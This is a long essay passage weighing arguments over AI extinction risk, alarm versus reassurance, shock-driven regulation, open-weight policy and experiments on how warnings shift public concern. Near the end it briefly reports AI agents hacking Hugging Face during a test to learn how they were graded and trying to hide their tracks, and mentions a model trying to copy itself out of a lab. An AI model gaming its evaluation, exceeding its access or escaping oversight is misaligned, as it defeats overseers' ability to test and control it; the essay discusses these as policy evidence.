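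In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) addressed people who thought safety work could wait until artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) was close. Waiting makes sense only if some event will make it clear to everyone that it's time to begin, and he argued that no event will.

Part of his case is historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Both men meant that they didn't yet see how to do it, which feels much the same two years before success as fifty. People outside the leading project know even less. Researchers can't go by how difficult their work feels either, because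 companies pay them to do whatever is difficult at the time. A reader of the essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the last, the person rolling correctly expects to need twenty more, so the expectation never warns them that the 1 is about to come up.

Yudkowsky also doubted that confident talk of distant AGI rested on any model of progress. He once asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers, one of which was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. He also cites a survey of machine-learning researchers, whose forecasts weren't solid enough to plan by. Those asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 121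 years, while those asked about every *task* gave the same chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky thought people were saying what sounded proper. A reader suggested instead that the first group, having just estimated dates for a series of single occupations, may have pushed "all occupations" later to be consistent, and another reader confirmed this from the survey's design.

His prediction that nobody would agree on a sign has held up well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, lists feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and driving cars. AI systems have since managed them, and most people did not conclude that AGI was near. He also expected that people would always fear looking stupid if they acted on the worry, which has held up less well. The scientists and company heads who signed the extinction statement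 in May 2023 made the worry respectable among experts, even though there was no agreed sign. Dismissal may have delayed this change, but it did not prevent it.

The essay also suggests a fair way to treat people who say it's too early to act. Yudkowsky, borrowing an example from Russell, writes that if everyone knew aliens would land in thirty years, someone who proposed doing nothing yet ought to have a schedule of what to do and when to start. Sceptics have a plan if they can name the evidence that would change their minds and what they would then do. Without one, they will probably keep putting off action.

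### What insiders keep to themselves

People inside AI companies will probably see trouble before regulators do. Critics of dismissal argue that these insiders hesitate to report it if they expect the report to sound silly, and that outsiders then take their silence as a sign that all is well.

The main evidence is a 1968 psychology experiment, which Yudkowsky retells. Latané and Darley sat students in a room with a questionnaire and let smoke in. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. When three real students sat together, someone responded in only three of eight groups (38%). In the other five, nobody did anything, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had independently had a 75% chance of responding, at least one would have responded in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight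 groups is a small sample, but Yudkowsky had read several replications and variations and thought the effect was blatant.

Each student tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A fire alarm solves the problem, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Yudkowsky couldn't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there had been a fire. People leave anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, and nobody will look foolish for leaving.

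The same thing could happen in an AI laboratory. Yudkowsky noticed that two famous members of his panel stayed quiet while the rest agreed that AGI was very far off, though he doesn't say what those two believed. In remarks that NDTV published from its summit, Russell said that pretty much all the leading chief executives had admitted an enormous risk to humanity. He said that in private they say "I wish I could stop", but that only Dario Amodei had said so publicly. But a chief executive may keep quiet because of investors and competitors, even without fear of ridicule.

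Russell also supplied the best evidence on the other side. In a later interview, NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he said that more than 1,000 researchers at the leading AI companies had signed a letter warning of enormous risk, and that a few had resigned. Ridicule evidently didn't silence them. But a joint letter avoids the problem in the smoke experiment, because each person who signs knows that others are signing too. An engineer who sees one model behaving strangely has to report it alone. The experiment makes it plausible that calm colleagues would discourage her from reporting it. It is much weaker evidence that a politician on television would, and her manager's attitude probably matters more.

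### Officials who need people to believe them later

One argument is that officials who have played down a danger lose credibility in an emergency, when they most need people to follow their instructions. This holds only if events sometimes turn out worse than officials said, and if the public punishes officials more for understating a danger than for overstating it.

Peter Sandman, an American consultant on risk communication, has been making this case for decades. In *Dilemmas in Emergency Communication Policy* (2003), a guide he wrote for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), he recommends that officials who have to describe a danger before anyone knows how bad it is err on the alarming side, rather than make a best guess or err on the reassuring side. When people are already upset, he argues, overestimating a risk does a little damage, while underestimating it is "devastating".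 Officials who have to announce that things are worse than they thought lose much of their credibility the first time and the rest the second time.

One of Sandman's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. While many things were going wrong, the utility put out a news release saying that the plant was "cooling according to design". Months later, Sandman asked the utility's head of public relations to justify this, and he explained that the statement was true because engineers design nuclear plants to cool even after serious mistakes. Sandman thinks the statement still did irreparable damage to the company's credibility.

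Sandman also thinks that telling people not to worry fails to reassure them. People who are ambivalent about a danger tend to take whichever side they think others are neglecting, which he compares to a seesaw. When American rules made chemical plants tell their neighbours about the worst accident they could have, companies that called it too unlikely to worry about found their neighbours insisting on how terrible it would be. When companies instead dwelt on how many people they could kill, someone in the audience would soon ask whether this wasn't really very unlikely, and within an hour the audience would be telling the company to stop wasting everyone's time. Cass Sunstein also doubted that reassurance works, but he advised changing the subject, while Sandman advises talking about the worst case.

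Health agencies have adopted some of this advice. The CDC's communication office chose seven of Sandman's recommendations for its guidance to health officials, according to ORAU, a consortium of American universities. NWCPHP's *Don't Over Reassure*, a public-health training page, teaches that the public accepts a revised casualty estimate more easily if the number goes down. This shows that practitioners find the rule sensible. Sandman's evidence comes from cases in his work, and he says that other experts take more moderate or opposite positions.

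How far the rule applies to AI depends on the audience, the speaker and the wording. Sandman meant it for audiences that are worried or ambivalent, and said that people who don't care about a danger need different treatment. If President Trump calls the fear of AI a hoax and an AI system then causes a disaster, he and his agencies will have to ask the public to trust their instructions. Jensen Huang won't be running the emergency response, so his loss of credibility would matter less. A blackout caused by AI would badly undermine the claim that the fear is a hoax, but it would not contradict Huang's claim that the world won't end in 2030.

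### Repeated false alarms

People who warn of disasters that don't happen lose credibility too. Coxon has warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and if no catastrophe happens by then, many people will remember the warning. This can lead people to discount other warnings, as when some people in New Orleans ignored officials they remembered exaggerating.

Sandman's rule does not excuse exaggeration. He wouldn't present a worst case as the most likely one, and he has criticised health authorities for doing something similar. Emails listed on his website accuse the public health establishment of being dishonestly alarmist about vaping, at the risk of scaring people into smoking instead. According to his summary of talks he gave on COVID in 2025, he argued that public health experts often mislead the public for its own good and that this finally backfired during the pandemic.

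An invented example shows why both he and his critics have a point. A warner says that the chance of a major AI accident is 20% a year, and a reassurer says it is 2%. One of them is right, and the public starts out thinking each is equally likely to be. An accident in the first year is ten times as likely if the warner is right, so a reasonable public would then give the reassurer only a 9% chance (1 in 11) of being right. A year without an accident counts against the warner much less, because he gave it an 80% chance and the reassurer gave it 98%. After five such years, the warner still has about a 27% chance of being right, and it would take between eleven and twelve to bring that down to 9%.

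So the asymmetry that Sandman describes holds in this example, but only for a limited time. He had in mind emergencies like the anthrax attacks of 2001, which last weeks or months, whereas warnings about AI have already gone on for more than a decade. The example also shows that extreme claims are risky, since an accident would destroy the credibility of anyone who had put its chance at zero, as would one quiet year for anyone who had called it certain.

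### Law after a shock

*Shock-driven regulation* means rules that a government writes quickly, under public pressure, after an accident or scandal. The argument depends on four claims: a serious AI accident is fairly likely, the shock-driven regulation that follows will be costly and crude, early action would make the accident less likely or the regulation better, and dismissal is what prevents early action.

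A hypothetical example shows how much depends on each of these. Suppose the chance of a serious accident over some period is 30%, and an early rule that costs 10 units cuts that chance to 15%. If the accident happens, lawmakers pass a rushed law that costs 60 units.

| Choice | Cost now | Chance of accident | Cost of crash law | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 30% | 60 | 18 |
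| Early rule | 10 | 15% | 60 | 19 |
| Early rule, with preparation that halves the cost of the crash law | 10 | 15% | 30 | 14.5 |

If the early rule only makes an accident less likely, doing nothing costs slightly less, so talking lawmakers out of the rule would save a little. Acting early is clearly better if it also leaves the government with trained staff and a tested draft, which cut the cost of a law rushed through after an accident from 60 to 30.

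The result depends on the chance of an accident, *p*. Doing nothing costs 60*p* and the plain early rule costs 10 + 30*p*, so the rule costs less only if *p* is above 33%. With preparation, early action costs 10 + 15*p*, which is less than doing nothing if *p* is above 22%.

The table leaves out the direct harm of the accident, such as deaths or days without electricity. Counting this harm favours acting early, because the early rule prevents half the accidents. A direct harm of only 7 units would make even the plain early rule the better choice.

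Some well-placed people think the chance is far above these thresholds. Geoffrey Hinton says it's only a matter of time before AI causes a catastrophe like Chernobyl, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. In October 2026, many industry insiders told the news site Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. These are opinions, and a year without a major event will count against them.

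*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They expected Democrats to do well in the midterm elections and then move fast to shut AI down. They also expected obstacles, including a Congress ill-equipped to handle the issue, an economy that depends on building data centres, and the many models that anyone can already download. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and that these are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

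By this account, the companies prepared mainly by racing to educate members of Congress. Executives saw no chance of regulation passing then, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. A hurried legislature uses whatever drafts and expertise are at hand, and if the government has prepared nothing, those may be the industry's. The resulting law could then be too weak instead of too harsh. The harshest ideas also came before any such disaster, since Democrats had already proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development.

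The article does not show that dismissal is why Congress hasn't acted. Lawmakers may simply disagree about what to do, or think rules would help China. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face only three months earlier, so it evidently takes a worse accident than that for Congress to pass a rushed law.

Russell says that one AI chief executive, whom he won't name, expects governments not to regulate AI effectively until there is a "Chernobyl-scale disaster." The executive reportedly regards that as the best case. The alternative, Russell explains in Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, is something much bigger and perhaps irreversible later. The remark has appeared in several places, but always based on Russell's account of one person. Gilman therefore overstates the evidence in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* when he writes that the industry's own leadership has reached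 this conclusion.

Gilman also describes an event that counts against this argument. In 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release, because tests had shown alarming abilities in cyberattacks. No disaster had prompted the order, and the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later.

### Can a shock produce good law?

The executive's view implies an objection to the whole argument. If only a disaster gets politicians to cooperate, the law that follows may be better than anything they would have passed in calmer times. A Democratic aide made a similar point to Curi, citing cooperation during COVID and the 2008 financial crisis. In the example, suppose the crash law costs 60 but brings benefits worth 30, for a net cost of 30. Doing nothing now then has an expected cost of 9, well below the 14.5 for the plain early rule.

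But anyone who makes this case has to count the harm from the disaster itself. When Gilman asked Russell what an AI Chernobyl might look like, he described a cyberattack that blacks out a whole country or paralyses its financial system for weeks. By Russell's figures, Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost roughly a trillion dollars in today's money. Once the example includes a direct harm of 37 units or more, acting early is again the better choice. Accidents can also lead a society to lose the technology's benefits, as Russell argues happened with nuclear power. It makes sense to have a good draft law ready in case of a disaster, but the hope of a better law is a poor reason to let one happen.

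A weakness of early rules is that lawmakers write them when they know least. A rule written for the models of 2023 may fit those of 2026 badly, and companies and officials who have adapted to it may resist changing it. In the table, early action with preparation comes out 3.5 units better than doing nothing, but waiting is better if mistakes in the early rule outweigh that advantage.

A government can also prepare without regulating companies yet. Suppose it spends 3 units on expert staff, a confidential channel for insiders' reports and a draft law that outsiders have criticised. The chance of an accident stays at 30%, but the crash law costs 30 instead of 60. The expected total is 3 + 0.3 × 30 = 12, which is lower than any figure in the table. The early rule with preparation becomes the better choice only if the accident's direct harm is greater than about 17 units. People can support this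 spending without thinking a catastrophe is likely, but it's hard for a government to ask for the money while its leader is calling the danger a hoax.

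## The case that extinction talk steers policy to the wrong risks

Some people think the idea that AI could cause human extinction is fiction, but still want far more regulation of AI than exists. They say AI already does serious harm through biased decisions, surveillance, lost jobs and misinformation, and that fear of extinction makes lawmakers focus on the wrong risks. They disagree with both Marc Andreessen, who wants governments to let companies build AI as fast as they can, and Stuart Russell, who thinks governments have neglected the danger of superintelligence.

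In *No need to wait for the future*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings by writing that it is important to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". They used this dismissal to demand more attention to AI's present harms. Their examples, which the Oxford Internet Institute also published, include an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

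Critics of this kind make two arguments, either of which could be right without the other. One is that extinction talk uses up attention and money needed to address present harms. The other is that rules designed to contain a superintelligence do damage of their own.

### Limited attention

The best-known version of the distraction argument is a June 2023 Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argues that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. If so, alarm can backfire, because a government that believes a machine could take over the world may decide to build it first.

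Four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, made the argument at greater length after the extinction statement of May 2023. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that governments can pass only so many laws a year and that academics can't study every danger at once. They compare extinction by AI to a meteor strike, which society spends relatively little to prevent because it is unlikely and prevention would take money from more pressing work. Russell also used an asteroid comparison, but he argued the opposite by imagining one already on course to hit Earth. Which comparison fits better depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, which remains unsettled.

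Richards and colleagues object to making research on extinction a global priority, though they don't want it to stop. They claim that prioritising extinction may hinder work on known risks, but that work on known risks doesn't hinder efforts to prevent extinction. For example, a superintelligence might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it, and they argue that the best defence is to teach people to resist the manipulation that scammers already practise with AI.

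That answer works well for manipulation but is less convincing for a machine that resists being switched off, since fixing a biased hiring program teaches engineers little about that problem. The distraction argument also assumes that attention is finite. If it is, work on bias takes time away from work on extinction risk, which counts against the asymmetry.

O'Shaughnessy, then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, looked for signs of this distraction in actual policy in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023). The White House had just negotiated voluntary commitments with leading AI companies, but the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any that existed. O'Shaughnessy thought this largely spared the companies responsibility for the products they were already bringing to market. When Sam Altman of OpenAI testified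 to Congress, he proposed licences for future models and, by O'Shaughnessy's account, brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. The British government was planning an AI summit about "safety" rather than privacy, labour or human rights.

O'Shaughnessy also worried that treating AI as a matter of national security would move decisions to places like the National Security Council and the G7, which leave out civil rights groups and less powerful countries. The linguist Emily Bender, who wrote *The AI Con* with the sociologist Alex Hanna, made a related complaint about the news coverage of September 2026. "We need many different kinds of expertise", she told Prospect, to counter the power that technology companies are amassing.

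These examples show that policymakers were thinking about future systems, but not that the White House would have won commitments on bias or jobs if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. Companies have their own reasons to prefer promises about products they haven't built yet, and a government that relies on voluntary commitments can get only what companies will agree to.

The argument also depends on whether alarm changes the total attention AI gets. Suppose a legislative committee spends ten days a year on AI, all of them on present harms. If the total stays at ten and extinction takes four, present harms get six. But if alarm raises the total to twenty and extinction takes eight, present harms get twelve, two more than before. Richards and colleagues accept that talk of rogue AI could draw attention to AI safety, though they fear this could backfire.

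The evidence that talk of extinction crowds out concern about other AI risks is mixed at best. In an experiment, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about extinction did not make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. American state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024, the year after the extinction statement, and passed dozens of them. These counts don't measure the quality of the bills, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that legislators were too distracted to regulate AI.

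Extinction talk might also do harm by making today's AI seem more capable than it is. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, argues that people who hear that superhuman AI is six to ten years away may assume that current systems are robust enough for jobs they can't do. Hospitals have already put too much trust in one such system, a widely used tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the illness. But ordinary overconfidence is enough to explain that mistake, and Salvaggio doesn't measure how much extinction talk adds to it.

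### Resilience and non-proliferation

Extinction talk could produce the wrong rules even if it distracts nobody, argue Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades and under human control. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, which gives governments time to respond. They think the main dangers come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends.

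Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe in which AI acts against its makers' intentions a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 because they didn't yet know its path precisely, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that research can do the same for AI. Until then, they consider estimates of the probability too poorly grounded to use in policy, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to work from.

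They therefore reject weighing a rule's cost against the expected harm it prevents. They prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

*Resilience*, as they use the word, is a society's capacity to deal with harm, which it builds by acting in advance to limit the damage. Measures that build it include email filters that catch phishing messages, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and hiring technical experts in government. *Non-proliferation* means limiting how many people or organisations can get powerful AI. Its tools include requiring licences to build or distribute powerful models, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download.

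Resilience and non-proliferation conflict most sharply over open-weight models. Someone who fears that a model could escape human control has good reason to want such models banned, because no government can recall a model once thousands of people have copies. If only a few companies hold powerful models, officials can watch those companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a ban would make ordinary AI more dangerous. It would leave the market to a few suppliers, and when many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A ban would also keep outside researchers from examining the most capable models and could deprive defenders of useful tools. Criminals and hostile states could ignore licensing rules, and enforcement would get harder as training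 became cheaper.

| Policy | If people can keep AI under control | If a model could escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Ban open-weight models | Fewer suppliers, shared flaws, less outside research | Officials can watch the few companies that hold dangerous models |
| Allow them | More competition, more access for defenders | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Require reports of incidents and protect whistleblowers | Officials learn about failures sooner | Officials learn about failures sooner |

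Narayanan and Kapoor admit that promoting open models could "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence" if they are wrong about AI, so by their own standard neither a ban nor open release is safe. They recommend cautiously encouraging open models while being ready to change course. But a government can't take back a released model, whereas it can lift a ban, even if the market power the ban created may take years to undo. This is a reason to be more careful about open release than their argument suggests, at least for the most capable models.

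Their case also depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. In 2025 they argued that tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, who can search their own systems and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. If that changed, they wrote, restricting such tools might make sense. By September 2026 they thought it plausible that AI agents would change the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. They still prefer helping defenders to withholding powerful models, but one of their main reasons is now less certain.

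### What counts as an extraordinary measure

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of what Narayanan and Kapoor said about the economy but thought AI's risks justified "extraordinary" government action. They replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, burdens someone other than the person who would do the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification needs to be.

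This test is useful because it separates measures that people often lump together. Getting early access to a new model and warning hospitals about the flaws it can exploit is a fairly mild step for a government, far less drastic than requiring official approval before any company can publish a model. The Commerce Department's 2026 order suspending Anthropic's Fable 5 had at least two of the three features, since it came before any disaster and burdened the developer rather than an attacker.

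Narayanan and Kapoor argue that non-proliferation worked as well as it did for nuclear weapons because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. Open-weight models, they wrote, were at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions could delay proliferation by only a few months. That delay may still be valuable if defenders use it to fix their systems, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor accept testing before release.

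They also fear that governments would keep demanding new powers as the technology advanced. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Online banking and shopping later came to depend on encryption. But courts and officials eventually undid those restrictions, so the example also shows that a democracy can give up such powers.

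Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments neglect resilience because it is harder than restricting companies. To strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids against AI-assisted attacks, Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of organisations have to change what they do, whereas restricting a company can take a single executive order. By May 2026, they wrote, there was still no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, even though people on both sides of the argument about extinction wanted it. If Congress can't pass rules that both sides want, extinction talk is probably not the main thing stopping it from regulating present harms.

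### Rules that serve both concerns

Brauner and Chan, then doctoral researchers working on AI safety, take extinction risk seriously in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), but they reject the choice between preventing extinction and addressing present harms. They argue that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction too. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are more skeptical of extinction risk, reach a similar conclusion. Their list of policies that would help whatever happens with AI includes incident reporting, whistleblower protection, transparency requirements, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government.

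One rule can address both present harms and catastrophic risks. A whistleblower law could protect an employee who reports that a company's hiring software rejects disabled applicants, and also one who reports that a model tried to copy itself out of a laboratory. An auditor with access to a company's records could look for either problem.

Lawmakers can agree on "incident reporting" and still disagree about what counts as an incident. A law that covers only deaths and large financial losses from frontier models would miss biased hiring software, and one that covers only products on the market would miss accidents during testing. The two sides can therefore support the same rule only if it covers both kinds of harm, and they would still disagree about licences and open-weight models.

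Shared rules also don't answer what to do if the sceptics are wrong. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, put this question to the journal *Nature*, whose editors had called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and "not constructive". They argue that people expect influential bodies to consider what happens if they are mistaken, and that the editors had failed to do so. This objection doesn't require extinction to be likely. An editor who thinks the chance is small can still explain what evidence would change that view and what governments should do in the meantime.

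Other critics have done better at saying what would change their minds. Richards and colleagues would take extinction more seriously if they saw developments such as a fully automated economy, from mining to chip-making, or autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. They argue that a superintelligence would need people to keep it going until machines can run the whole supply chain. Their list is close to the kind of schedule that Eliezer Yudkowsky asked sceptics for. But both developments would come very late, and people might have little time left to act if safety research takes decades.

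### The agents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test to find out how they were being graded. The incident is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's (2025) claim, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Their original essay had also assumed that a badly behaved system would fail in low-stakes settings and be redesigned before anyone gave it real power, which offers little reassurance if the system can do damage during testing.

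In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had given too little attention to the risks of development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't think the incidents show that catastrophe is near. OpenAI had failed to take adequate precautions, and known methods would have prevented the attack, though more capable agents will need better methods. Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. Jensen Huang also wants to rely on liability, but they call for standards on how AI companies organise and govern themselves as well, which they see as a way to slow the companies down.

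They also cite the incidents as evidence that danger grows gradually, because the agents' bad behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and poor at covering their tracks. This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because nobody would know about an agent that had hidden its tracks well. A long run of incidents that investigators caught early would be better evidence than a few months of them.

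In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says that Anthropic and OpenAI have no idea how to build a superintelligence, and he compares OpenAI's experiments to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway. He blames the companies' recklessness on their belief in superintelligence, since people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. He relies partly on conversations with people connected to the companies, and he admits that OpenAI's hopes of selling shares to the public may also have played a part. He wants intervention against the companies because he thinks their commitment to superintelligence leaves them unable to reform themselves. He writes that the Anthropic employees' statements about extinction were his last straw. In *The AIs Are Not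 Going Rogue* (2026), Archer and Nobel Suhendra likewise deny that the systems are going rogue but warn that they still pose risks.

### Doubt about extinction without deregulation

Doubting that AI will cause extinction, or even mocking the idea, doesn't commit anyone to supporting less regulation. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses the fear but calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the fear of extinction with more respect but want less regulation than that, since they oppose licensing. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid thing to worry about and said he was glad that people were researching them.

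Politicians can still use these critics' doubts to argue against rules the critics support. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online law journal, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation, job losses or environmental damage. A senator who quotes them to block such a law would be misusing their work. Critics who call extinction fears "science fiction" make this misuse easier, because the phrase is simpler to repeat than a list of proposed rules. They also risk offending people who fear extinction and would otherwise help them pass rules on whistleblowers and incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor count building trust within the AI community as part of resilience, which is a practical reason to argue with people who fear extinction instead of ridiculing them.

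## Whether alarm and reassurance change what the public fears and wants

All three positions assume that messages about AI change how much people fear it, and that fear changes what people want from government. If either assumption is false, what Coxon or Huang says on television matters much less. Experiments support the first assumption fairly well for warnings, and the second less well. They provide very little evidence about the effects of reassurance.

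### What headlines about catastrophe do

The largest test of warnings is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to find out whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms, as the distraction argument predicts.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced the samples by ideology and gender, but that doesn't make them representative of either country. Each participant saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as biased decisions, five about AI's benefits, or none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style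 of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated possible outcomes on up to three measures. Capability was how likely AI was to cause an outcome "or be capable of causing" it, likelihood covered the next ten years, and impact was how significant the outcome would be if it happened. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the average ratings.

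| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | *p* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
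| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by luck (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

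Reading five headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and Hoes and Gilardi found the effect again when they repeated the test. The effect is modest, but people had read only a few sentences. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly, except in the May experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less. That drop of 0.42 is the largest change in the table and only just misses the threshold, but it did not recur in June with a larger sample. The article's title slightly overstates these results, which show no consistent distraction from present harms but can't rule out a small one.

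The capability question also has a weakness. Hoes and Gilardi noticed after the first experiment that it may mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. All the effects they report on views of catastrophe come from this question. Someone who has just read that AI is becoming very powerful may give a higher score without thinking a disaster is any more probable, and whether a rule is worth its cost depends on that probability.

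In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more careful than the title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts this for individuals but points out that funding, expertise and regulators' attention could still be affected. A foundation with a fixed budget can shift money away from work on bias even if its staff care about bias as much as before.

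Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that warnings raise concern, but they show very little about reassurance. One group read headlines about AI's benefits, and the article gives no estimate of how those headlines changed either kind of concern. Even if it did, good news about AI isn't the same as reassurance about catastrophe, because someone can believe that AI will find new medicines and also that it may kill everyone. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants whether they supported AI policies or would sign a petition for responsible AI, but the article doesn't report how the headlines affected their answers, so it provides no evidence about what people want after reading warnings.

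### Which warnings persuade whom

Other studies also find that warnings raise concern, by amounts that vary with the message and the audience. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested a one-sentence warning that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". It barely changed support for developing AI, which was 55% among people who read it and 58% among those who read neither a warning nor a promise. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about harm from AI, and every version raised their concern.

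*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the biggest shift, which followed a talk and two-sided conversation about extinction at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the risk from AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and afterwards 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But people who attend an event on AI extinction, and already put the risk at around 50%, aren't typical of the public. The study also had no comparison group, so some attendees may have raised their estimates because the event made it obvious which answer the speaker favoured.

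People at Harvard who already knew the subject changed their views least, as one would expect if warnings mostly influence people who haven't thought much about the question.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise anyone, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Much of the paper reviews older psychology research, looks at Google searches, and reuses a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. The Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, had already published that survey. The paper's new data come from a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025.

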